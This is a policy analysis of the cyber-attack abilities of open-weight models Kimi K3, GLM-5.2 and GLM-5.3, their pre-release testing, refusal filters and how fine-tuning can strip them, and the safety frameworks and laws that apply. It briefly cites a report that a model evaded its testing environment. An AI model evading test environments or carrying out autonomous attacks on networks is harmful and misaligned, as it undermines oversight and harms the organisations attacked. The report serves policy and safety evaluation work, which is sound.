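K3's one complete run is the most important result of the assessment. The four publicly released models that had completed The Last Ones in earlier tests were all closed, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts each. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, stalled at around step 11. Once Moonshot published K3's weights, people could download a model that sometimes finishes the attack by itself.

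One success in ten attempts gives only a very rough estimate of K3's reliability. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 0.3% to 45%, so K3's success might have been luck, or K3 might be nearly as reliable as some of the closed models. If the true rate is 10%, someone who made seven attempts would have a 52% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^7).

Repeated attempts would be much harder on a real network. The Last Ones has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built path to the goal. At a company with a competent security team, each failed attempt would be another chance for the team to notice the intruder. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems if someone directs it to and gives it access to the network. That conclusion is reasonable given one success, and many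 small organisations have networks of that kind, but the success is little evidence that K3 could attack well-defended ones.

### Why the US models ran without their filters

The closed US models ran without their system-level safeguards, as in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment. With those safeguards on, a blocked request would count as a failed task and might make a capable model look incompetent. K3 is far behind the US models on this measure of maximum ability.

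Ordinary customers get the filtered versions, so the 76.2% figure applies to people with special access, such as the developer's own staff or vetted security firms. It would also apply to someone who stole the weights. A criminal with a normal account would get less, but the institutes didn't measure how much less.

Moonshot reports that 10% of the tasks in its in-house coding benchmark triggered GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber guard. Such a filter would presumably interrupt exploit building much more often. Attackers do get past filters, so they can use some of the model's capability, but it could easily be less than the maximum that the institutes measured.

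K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations in either test. The institutes don't say how often K3 refused, so it can't be compared precisely with GLM-5.2, which refused none of its ten tasks. They also don't report asking K3 questions with an openly malicious purpose, which GLM-5.2 mostly refused and K3 may refuse too.

The same scores are therefore compatible with two conclusions about risk. A government that wants to know who could build the most dangerous exploits should worry more about the closed models and the security of their weights. The 76.2% is less relevant to someone deciding whether to publish K3. They should compare K3 with what a malicious person could already use, which was GLM-5.2 without restrictions and the closed models behind their filters. K3 improved on GLM-5.2 in both tests, but nobody has published a comparison of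 K3 with the publicly available versions of the closed models.

### Whether the tests understated K3

Each run of The Last Ones ended after 100 million tokens. One objection is that this limit was unfair to K3, which reasons at length before acting. At launch Moonshot offered only the highest of its planned reasoning settings, so K3 could not be set to use fewer tokens. In a long attack, the model must also reread its earlier work repeatedly, and if that text counts towards the limit, a verbose model will reach the limit sooner.

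The objection is plausible for The Last Ones. AISI acknowledged in its earlier study that its set-up probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, and SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 solved about twice as many CyberGym tasks with a much larger token budget. However, a bigger budget also helps other models. When AISI raised the limit on its short cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used a larger set of tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still matched the same closed models. K3 would probably get further into the network with more tokens, but the gap between it and the US models might not shrink.

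The token limit also can't easily explain the ExploitBench result. If the institutes kept CAISI's earlier cap of 300 messages of any length, K3's long reasoning did not bring it closer to the limit. A cap on messages could even help a model that reasons more in each one.

Moonshot's launch post suggests another way the tests could have understated K3's abilities. The company trained the model with all of its earlier reasoning available at each step, and warns that its output can become highly unstable if the surrounding software doesn't pass that reasoning back. CAISI preserved GLM-5.2's reasoning, as Z.ai recommends, but the joint assessment doesn't say whether the institutes did the same for K3. Such an error would affect both tests, so it could explain more than the token limit could.

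If K3 is better than its scores, its release is more worrying, because an attacker doesn't have to stop at 100 million tokens. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens of new input, $0.30 per million for input its servers have recently processed, and $15 per million for output. If 90% of a 100-million-token run were repeated input and nearly all the rest were new input, the run would cost about $57 plus the charge for output. Almost anybody could afford to double that budget. The institutes' figures are best read as K3's performance on a standard token budget, and a determined user could get more from it.

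### What could change in four days

The assessment appeared four days before the deadline for the weights. In that time Moonshot could not realistically have trained K3 to refuse agentic cyber tasks, checked that it still worked well on ordinary programming and had outsiders repeat the tests. Moonshot could have postponed the release, but *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that it published the weights on July 27. The licence requires large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, and successful products to display the model's name. These conditions protect Moonshot's commercial interests but would not stop criminals from using the model.

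The institutes reported that K3 was stronger than any earlier open-weight model they had tested and that its safeguards had not prevented offensive work. They also described K3 as significantly weaker than the best US models and didn't ask Moonshot to delay, which a company could have taken as a reason to go ahead. The first two findings matter more because the release can't be undone.

Moonshot's schedule limited the testers, who had a week between the API launch and publication and ran a narrow set of tests. AISI had planned to wait until the weights were public before testing K3 in the same way as GLM-5.2. This would allow a better comparison but come too late to affect the release. Moonshot said it was using the time before the release to settle technical details with hosting companies and software maintainers. It could have given outside evaluators access at the same stage as those partners,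 or waited for the evaluators' results before naming a release date.

Four days' notice was still of some use to defenders. They learned that a downloadable model would soon be able to complete an attack on a simple network, so a company with an exposed system could prioritise an overdue repair. But few organisations can fix years of neglected software in four days.

K3 is also too large for most private machines. Moonshot published the weights at about four bits per parameter, which still takes up about 1,400 gigabytes, and it recommends running the model on at least 64 connected AI chips. Renting access is much simpler, and by August 10 a single researcher had tested the published weights on Together, a cloud company, with no filter between him and the model.

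### One comparison of the hosted model with the published weights

That researcher was Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*. He compared K3 as Moonshot hosts it with the published weights on Together, which is close to the comparison that GLM-5.2 still lacks. In one test he used short prompts, some of them harmless and the others unsafe:

| Version of K3 | Refused or blocked: harmless prompts | Refused or blocked: unsafe prompts |
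|---|---|---|
| Hosted by Moonshot | 70% | 98% |
| Published weights, hosted by Together | 4% | 86.5% |

Agarwal attributes most of the difference to a filter in front of Moonshot's model, because most of the harmless prompts got an empty reply. If he is right, honest users have good reason to prefer the published weights, which answered nearly all of the harmless prompts. The weights also answered more of the unsafe prompts, about one in seven compared with one in fifty.

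This is weak evidence, partly because Agarwal turned K3's reasoning off for the published weights but left it on for the hosted model, so he can't separate the effect of the filter from that of the reasoning. An empty reply doesn't prove that a filter intervened either, since a model can use up its token allowance while reasoning and have none left for the answer. The refusal figures in the audit's appendix are also hard to reconcile with those in the main text. Repeating the test with the same reasoning setting on both versions would remove the biggest problem.

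The audit suggests that K3 has some refusal training, since the published weights refused most of the unsafe prompts without a filter. K3 would then resemble GLM-5.2, which refuses many harmful questions but carries out agentic cyber tasks. This comparison is tentative because the prompts in Agarwal's test were not specifically about hacking.

### Moonshot's response

Moonshot was slow to answer its critics in public. In August, The Straits Times reported in *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* that a US security firm considered K3 to lack cyber guardrails, and that Moonshot did not immediately comment. On August 6, Agarwal invited the company to reply to his findings, but he had received no reply when he published four days later.

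In October Moonshot did address the general concern. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version trained without these precautions scored 90.5%, so the precautions doubled the share of tasks the model failed. Nobody outside the company had verified these results. K3.1 Pro still did better than K3, so people who download it get a more capable hacking tool than its predecessor, although a less capable one than Moonshot could have released.

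Moonshot says it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a modest commitment while closed models set the frontier, because an open-weight model could match the best of them without extending it, and anyone could then use that capability without the closed models' filters. A limit based on the strongest model already available for download would be much stricter, and K3 would have exceeded it.

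It isn't clear whether the July assessment prompted the change. Moonshot did not connect the two in its reported remarks, and the Chinese government had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools the week before the announcement. K3.1 Pro became available through the API on October 23, and Moonshot released the weights in early November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Outside testers again had less than two weeks with the model before anyone could download it.

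## Safety frameworks and risk assessments: what developers published and what the law asks

In October 2026, three months after publishing K3's weights, Moonshot announced a limit on which weights it would publish. A safety framework is meant to set such limits in advance. A pre-deployment risk assessment then checks a model against them before anyone outside the company can use it.

The Next Web reported in August that Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Z.ai did not answer questions from TechCrunch, which had covered SaferAI's tests. It also did not report results that outsiders could use to judge the risk. Besides the missing safeguard results, CAISI notes that Z.ai gave none for cyber capability or for agent security, which is how well a model resists instructions that an attacker hides in, for example, an email.

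Z.ai has confirmed that it had no published safety framework, choosing the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)" in a company survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it has seven outside experts grade the companies. It stopped collecting evidence on June 3, thirteen days before the weights of GLM-5.2 came out, but The Next Web's report covers the release itself.

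In July 2025, when it was still called Zhipu AI, the company had told the Future of Life Institute (2025) the opposite, that it had published a framework and was putting it into practice. That November the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared companies' frameworks and could not find one from Z.ai. Zhipu may have counted a document that the institute would not call a safety framework, or someone may have selected the wrong answer. The 2026 answer is more believable, because a company has little reason to deny having a framework it could link to.

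### What Zhipu promised in Seoul

In May 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the voluntary promises in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories had until the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. Zhipu had still not published one when GLM-5.2 came out, 16 months after the deadline.

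The signatories also promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models before release, and to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable. They would not release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They were to take advice on the thresholds from their home governments, among others, and explain publicly how they chose them.

None of this was written specifically for open weights, and the commitments mention weights only when they call for protecting unreleased ones. But a risk assessment has to consider how well a company's safeguards work against foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that someone will remove the refusals from a downloadable model. An assessment of only the model as shipped would therefore miss much of what the signatories agreed to examine.

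Z.ai could defend itself in two ways. First, it could say that GLM-5.2 was never a frontier model. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about equal overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. However, Z.ai's own marketing placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, which would weaken this defense. Second, the commitments let a company withhold details that are commercially sensitive or would increase risk. That might justify leaving out a test result, but Z.ai still promised to publish a framework.

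Other signatories besides Z.ai missed the deadline. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025. Ten of them were among the original 16 signatories. The six signatories missing from the list were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (Z.ai). Nobody can fine a company for breaking a voluntary promise, and more than a third of the signatories apparently decided that the damage to their reputations was acceptable.

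### Tests that a company may have run without publishing them

A missing document doesn't prove that Z.ai did no testing. In the 2025 survey, the company, also known as Zhipu, said that before releasing its flagship model it had tested how capable the model became when deliberately trained to excel at dangerous tasks. It said this demanding form of testing covered biology, chemistry, cyber-offence, persuasion and politics. OpenAI and xAI both said they had done no such tests on their flagship models.

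If that is true, Zhipu had run a test well suited to open weights, since anyone who downloads a model can train it the same way. But its 2026 answer appears to cover only deception and autonomy, and does not mention biology or cyber-offence. If accurate, its answers to the two surveys suggest that the company tested fewer kinds of misuse as its models became more capable. The answers are unverified, and the institute says it has to assume that companies' reports are truthful.

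Z.ai also reported a written policy of notifying the authorities when testing shows that a model exceeds the company's "unacceptable-risk" threshold. Following this policy requires a threshold, so Z.ai may have an internal rule that resembles part of a safety framework. However, outsiders cannot find out where the threshold is or whether GLM-5.2 came near it. Publishing the rule would be an easy improvement.

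Most of the safety work Z.ai describes protects its hosted service. In 2026 it listed a "Safety Center" with more than ten technical staff, who work on jailbreak prevention, classifiers and controls for its online products. It also said it had tested its ability to roll a deployed model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, though a rollback would help only with the copy behind Z.ai's own API.

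Z.ai later delayed releasing the weights of the model after GLM-5.2 for safety tests, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which also suggests that the company does some testing. Z.ai may have assessed some of GLM-5.2's risks, but it gave nobody outside the company a way to check.

### What other developers of open weights have published

Z.ai's position is common among developers of open-weight models, as the following table shows. The grades, from the 2026 index, run from A+ to F. The last column draws on the institute's 2026 survey and covers tests in which a developer trained a model to excel at dangerous tasks.

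| Developer | Among the first Seoul signatories | Published safety framework | Grade for frameworks | Test of a model trained for dangerous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | gpt-oss, in biology and cyber |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (as Google) | Yes | C | Unclear from the survey |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | Unclear from the survey |
| Z.ai | Yes (as Zhipu) | No | D- | Apparently, in deception and autonomy |
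| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | Did not answer |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | Did not answer |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | F | Did not answer |
| Moonshot AI | No | Not on METR's 2025 list | Not graded | Not surveyed |
| Xiaomi | No | Not on METR's 2025 list | Not graded | Not surveyed |

The three developers in the table with published frameworks are American and also sell closed models. They have the most staff and money for this work, and they face more pressure from regulators and large customers. Nationality doesn't explain everything, since Mistral is French and did worse than Z.ai. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI didn't answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Z.ai did, which is partly why much more is known about its failings.

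A company's framework is also not a risk assessment of any particular open-weight model. The Future of Life Institute graded OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta on their closed flagship models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark. A hospital that wants to download one of Google's Gemma models can learn very little about that model from a good grade on those tests. It needs to know which tests Google ran on Gemma, and whether Google also tested an altered copy.

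OpenAI's framework treats open-weight and closed releases differently. The company told the institute that it did not train GPT-5.5 for dangerous tasks because it was keeping the weights private. Instead, it tested a version without the usual refusals, which it considers enough when users can reach a model only through its own service. For gpt-oss, whose weights it published, OpenAI did the extra training and published the results. This distinction is sensible, and a framework for open-weight models should at least include it.

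Meta's framework was less clear about who decides whether to release a model. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that a leadership team could approve a release, halt it or ask for more tests, but that the team's membership was unclear. The framework also stated a commitment to releasing models openly, while Mark Zuckerberg had written that summer that the company would be "careful about what we choose to open source". Together, the two statements indicated that Meta might keep some weights private, but not which test result would lead it to do so.

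### What the EU requires of open models

The EU AI Act has a separate category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause serious, large-scale harm. Every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks, must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

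Open models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, a provider has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The MIT licence on GLM-5.2 appears to meet that condition. Kimi K3's licence probably does not, because Moonshot requires large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that impose extra conditions on users above a certain size.

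The exemption has a limited effect on safety, because neither the duties it removes nor the two it keeps, on copyright and training data, require the provider of an ordinary model to test whether the model can help with a cyberattack. A developer can therefore publish the weights of an ordinary model in Europe and comply fully with the Act without ever assessing how the model could be misused.

If a model poses systemic risk, its provider loses the exemption, whatever the licence. The provider must then evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, and can try to show that the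 model does not pose systemic risk.

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with a systemic-risk model write a safety framework, decide in advance who is responsible for each risk, and release the model only if its risks are acceptable. They send the EU's AI Office a report on the model and keep their records for at least ten years. Their safeguards must also withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, to a degree appropriate to how they release the model.

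That last requirement is very hard for an open-weight developer to meet, because fine-tuning can undo refusals. The developer would have to show that the model isn't dangerous without refusals, or keep the weights private. If the Code applies to open-weight models, it could therefore matter much more for them than for closed ones.

The Code requires signatories to publish only a summary of their framework, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral got an F for publishing nothing, but it has signed the Code, so it could have given the AI Office a framework that the public has never seen. People who download Mistral's models still have to trust a process they cannot inspect.

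### Whether GLM-5.2 passes the compute threshold

Training compute can be estimated with a standard rule:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of active parameters (those the model uses for any given token) and *D* the number of training tokens. Many large models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token, so training and running them takes much less computation than their full size suggests. The 6 comes from two operations per active parameter to process a token and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

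Suppose GLM-5.2 has 40 billion active parameters. Each training token then takes about 6 × 40 billion = 2.4 × 10^11 operations. Dividing 10^25 by this number gives about 42 trillion tokens:

| Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of the EU's 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 48% |
| 30 trillion | 7.2 × 10^24 | 72% |
| 42 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | 101% |

Developers of large models now commonly train on tens of trillions of tokens, so GLM-5.2 could fall on either side of the threshold. The answer also depends heavily on the assumed number of active parameters. The model would need 56 trillion tokens to reach the threshold with 30 billion active parameters, but only 33 trillion with 50 billion.

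The rule covers only the main training run, but the Act counts everything a developer does before release to make the model more capable, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes, can take a lot of compute because the model must write its attempts before learning from them. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter and learning from it takes six, for a total of about 3.2 × 10^11 operations per token for this model.

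If the main run used 30 trillion tokens, about 8.8 trillion tokens of such practice would push the total over the threshold. That is a lot, but developers have been putting much more of their compute into this stage. Long documents also take more compute per token than the rule suggests. These omissions all make the estimate too low, so a result just below 10^25 is weak evidence that a model is under the threshold.

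Training compute also accumulates across updates. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, so the newer model's total includes the older one's. A series of modest updates could eventually take a model over the threshold without any single large training run. Z.ai could settle whether GLM-5.3 exceeds the threshold by publishing the model's total.

The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, so it doesn't have to wait for that number. It may consider the model's size, training data, benchmark scores and how many people and businesses use it. These criteria give the Commission good reason to look closely at GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, both overall and in cyber. A regulator who looked only at compute might miss it and flag a larger model that was worse at hacking.

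### Who answers for a modified copy

Under EU law, someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model can become the provider of the new version, with duties limited to the changes they made. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original model. If training GLM-5.2 took 7.2 × 10^24 operations, the threshold would be 2.4 × 10^24, enough to train the model on 10 trillion more tokens.

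This rule's leniency is reasonable for a small company that adapts a model to its own language. A dental practice should not have to produce a systemic-risk assessment because it trained a chatbot on its appointment notes. But removing a model's refusals also takes very little compute compared with training it, so the person who does this would almost never become a provider. Z.ai remains the provider of the version it published.

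Other laws still apply to anyone who uses a modified copy to commit a crime, but the rules for AI providers do not assign the job of assessing that copy before people use it. The person who altered the model has no duty to assess it, and the original developer has one only if its own model poses systemic risk. In that case the developer should test an altered copy itself, because no one after it has both the resources and a duty to assess the copy.

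### Two state laws and a voluntary review in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The full set of duties applies only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

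The law does not exempt open weights. It counts a model as deployed once a developer makes it available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing the weights. But the law does not cover GLM-5.2, which falls far below its threshold of 10^26 operations. The model has 40 billion active parameters, so Z.ai would have had to train it on about 417 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, and no plausible amount of reinforcement learning would make up the difference.

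Z.ai's revenue is also too low for it to count as large. CAISI puts it at $105 million in 2025, about a fifth of the threshold. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same threshold. CAISI also says the company's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continued, revenue would first pass the threshold in 2028, at $840 million, so Z.ai would first count as large in 2029. By then the company would presumably have published several more generations of models.

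A revenue threshold is a reasonable way to spare start-ups from paperwork, but it suits open-weight developers badly because a model can spread widely while its developer's revenue stays under $500 million. When another company hosts Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and charges for access, the income goes to the host, and a self-hosted copy may earn nobody anything. Z.ai could probably afford to write a safety framework, since CAISI puts its market value in July 2026 at $65 billion, more than 600 times its revenue the year before.

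In 2026, the White House introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing models for cyber risk. The Next Web reports that it covers certain closed models but apparently not open ones so far. Starting with open models would make more sense, because their developers cannot correct a mistake after release.

According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, under an export-control directive that cited national security. The suspension was possible because the model ran on servers whose operator could comply. Such an order could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

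### What China's rules cover

Z.ai is mainly subject to Chinese law, which is stricter on AI services in some respects than US law. Rules from 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public to remove illegal content promptly, retrain their models where necessary, and report the content and users' misuse to the authorities. The 2026 index attributes Z.ai's low but passing grade largely to this regulatory environment rather than to the company's own initiative.

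These Chinese rules are written for services that somebody operates, so they don't require Z.ai to do anything about copies that people run themselves abroad. Graham Webster, a researcher at Stanford University, told reporters that the rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. A model could therefore comply with them and still build browser exploits.

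China also has a broader AI safety framework, which a national standards committee called TC260 first issued in September 2024 and has since updated. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version, which set out types of risk and general ways to deal with them, as a toolbox rather than a new hard law. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* divides responsibility for safety among developers, service providers and users, which is a reasonable principle for open models. But a company that ignores it faces no specific penalty, and the principle doesn't specify who should test a model before its weights are released.

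In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a closer match to the Western frameworks. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework covers severe risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. It sets "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. The framework is voluntary, but it would weaken any claim by Z.ai that a Chinese developer writing its own policy has to start from an American company's document or from nothing.

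None of the laws described here clearly required Z.ai to publish a safety framework for GLM-5.2. The EU might have required a risk assessment, depending on the model's total training compute, which Z.ai has not disclosed, but that assessment would have gone mostly to the AI Office, not the public. Z.ai's clearest obligation to the public was the voluntary commitment it made in Seoul.

### Whether a published framework makes a release safer

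The case for frameworks is strongest for open weights because the developer can't reverse a release. A company that has already announced a release date, promised the weights to hosting firms and seen a rival publish first is in a bad position to decide calmly how much risk is too much. If it wrote down its limit a year earlier, its staff can cite that limit. Outsiders can also compare the test results with it and object before the release.

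*Beyond the Binary* (2026) extends this idea by proposing several levels of openness between fully closed and fully open. To reach each level, a developer would have to complete a rigorous risk assessment and provide evidence of safety. Under such a scheme, Moonshot could have offered K3's weights to a limited group at first. Papadatos of SaferAI takes a firmer position, saying the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Under either approach, somebody would first have to measure the model's capabilities.

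Sceptics can point to weaknesses in the frameworks companies already have. The index's reviewers complain that the thresholds are rarely numerical, which makes it hard to tell when a company has crossed one. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the group that advises them on safety. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. A framework offers much less protection if the company can rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

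The institute's grades don't show that companies with frameworks do less harm, either. In its "current harms" category, which covers safety benchmarks, privacy, military use and real incidents, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a C- without a framework, while Meta and xAI, which have published frameworks, received a D- and an F. The comparison is crude, since Meta and xAI run huge social networks on which their products can do damage that a coding model cannot.

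Z.ai's defenders could add that GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests even though the company had no published policy. They could argue that a policy document would not have changed those answers, and that writing one might have taken time away from improving the model's refusals.

The problem with this last argument is that people with the weights can undo the refusals, so the important decision is whether the model would be acceptable without them. Developers can improve refusals without considering that question, but they have to answer it to write a serious framework for open weights. The sceptics are right that many existing frameworks are too vague to bind anyone. The remedy is to make them more specific by requiring a test on a copy with the refusals removed and stating which result would lead the company to keep the weights private.

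Publication also matters, even when a company tests conscientiously, because people who run an open-weight model take over much of the developer's responsibility for it and can't handle that well without knowing what the developer found. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the developers of large models became less transparent in 2025, after improving the year before, and that they rarely report results on safety-related benchmarks. A bank that installed GLM-5.2 in June had to guess how it would behave under attack or wait a month for CAISI's findings.

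## GLM-5.3: a release delayed for safety testing

Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on August 14, 2026, it said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. In their Reuters report, Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay.

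GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai attributes every improvement to post-training, the stage after the main training run in which a model practises tasks. In the model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it expanded this stage. Z.ai must have expected some improvement, because Axios reports that it deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had not intended the jump in the model's ability to build exploits. Developers therefore can't assume that an updated model carries roughly the same risk as the previous version.

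### What Z.ai held back

Z.ai delayed only the weights. In its launch post, quoted by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, Z.ai promised the weights "in two weeks" and meanwhile offered GLM-5.3 through its API, its coding subscription and ZCode, its programming product. Subscriptions started at $18 a month.

Z.ai planned to have selected security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings before it released the weights. In a statement carried by traeai, it said it was staging the release because the model's abilities "create clear dual-use risks". It also planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users through a "trusted access" programme. Axios reported that only selected partners would get GLM-5.3, presumably referring to this less restricted access.

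GLM-5.3 was in effect a closed model for two weeks. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the refusal training would come with the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged at launch that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were released.

The trusted-access programme makes little sense once the weights are public, because anyone can download the same model without being verified. Only the model's refusals then restrict the functions Z.ai wanted to reserve for verified users. Z.ai could have solved this by removing those abilities from the published version, but outside tests after the release found them intact.

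The delay also didn't cover the whole model family. Z.ai apparently released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters, under the MIT licence while the full model's weights were still unreleased. Anthropic later found that Flash could build working exploits too.

The full model's weights followed at the end of August with a new licence. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes one condition missing from GLM-5.2's MIT licence. Companies that sell access to hosted models and have more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. This gives Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud companies, which already have their own security teams and can identify their customers. Everyone else can run and fine-tune the model without a review, including people who host it privately to avoid being seen.

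### The scores Z.ai published

Z.ai published results on three cyber benchmarks. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, while ExploitBench and ExploitGym test how well it can turn flaws into working attacks.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
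| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 2 hours (of 869) | 105 | 29 | 36 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 6 hours (of 869) | 130 | 39 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

Z.ai labels the Anthropic column "Claude Fable 5", but Baptista and Chen identify the cyber scores as those of Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is Fable 5 without its cyber safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations.

GLM-5.3's CyberGym score got most of the attention because it was the highest in Z.ai's comparison. But the model beat Mythos 5 by only about ten of the 1,507 tasks, in a single run. Each score has a standard error of nearly one percentage point, so the two models are effectively tied. CyberGym no longer separates strong models well, since all eight models in Z.ai's comparison scored between 77% and 85%, and Tencent's multi-agent software had already scored 84.8% using GLM-5.2.

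Memorization may also inflate GLM-5.3's CyberGym score. Irregular, which had tested GLM-5.2 on long attacks, separately tested GLM-5.3's ability to find vulnerabilities in open-source code. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. CyberGym also uses public code with flaws that have already been fixed. Z.ai removed the version history and blocked most internet access so the model couldn't look up the answers, but it could still have remembered them from training.

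The exploit scores are more worrying. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's result on ExploitBench, although some of the gain could come from differences in scoring. Z.ai tested each task in three revisions and counted a marker as reached if the model reached it in any of them, which gives a higher score than a single attempt. Its figures for GLM-5.2 and K3 are identical to those UK AISI and CAISI published in July. If Z.ai copied those figures and the institutes did not combine attempts in this way, GLM-5.3 had an advantage. Z.ai says it followed the benchmark's official settings, so all three models may well have been scored the same way.

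On ExploitGym, Z.ai adjusted the time limits for how fast each model writes, using 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for K3. GLM-5.3 could therefore write almost three times as much in two hours. Comparing GLM-5.3's two-hour result with K3's six-hour result is fairer, since that gives each model at most about 850,000 tokens. GLM-5.3 still solved 105 tasks to K3's 70, so speed does not explain the difference.

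### What the two weeks changed

It is hard to find evidence that the delay changed anything. Z.ai lists 16 benchmarks in the model card, but it gives no refusal rate, findings from its security partners or risk assessment. It also doesn't mention any difference between the model it first offered and the weights it released. Two weeks is enough time for a short round of extra training, so the company may have trained the model to refuse more requests. It could have shown this by running the same refusal tests on both versions and publishing the results.

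On launch day, Z.ai opened a site disclosing 2,436 flaws that its GLM models had found in 269 software projects. Axios reports that more than 1,000 were high or critical severity and that some were in the Linux kernel. Finding them could be a large benefit, but attackers can exploit a flaw until somebody fixes it, and many open-source projects have few maintainers to do that. The models found these flaws before the delay, so the list isn't evidence of what the partners achieved with their early access.

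Two weeks was not much longer than the 11 days Moonshot left between K3's API launch and the release of its weights, which it did for ordinary business reasons and did not present as a safety measure. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of K3 during those 11 days. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, almost three weeks after the weights were due. In this respect, the public was better informed before K3's release.

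Z.ai also announced the length of the delay before it had the test results. If the partners had found something alarming, the company would have had to postpone a release it had already promised. A delay is more useful when the developer says in advance which findings would extend it.

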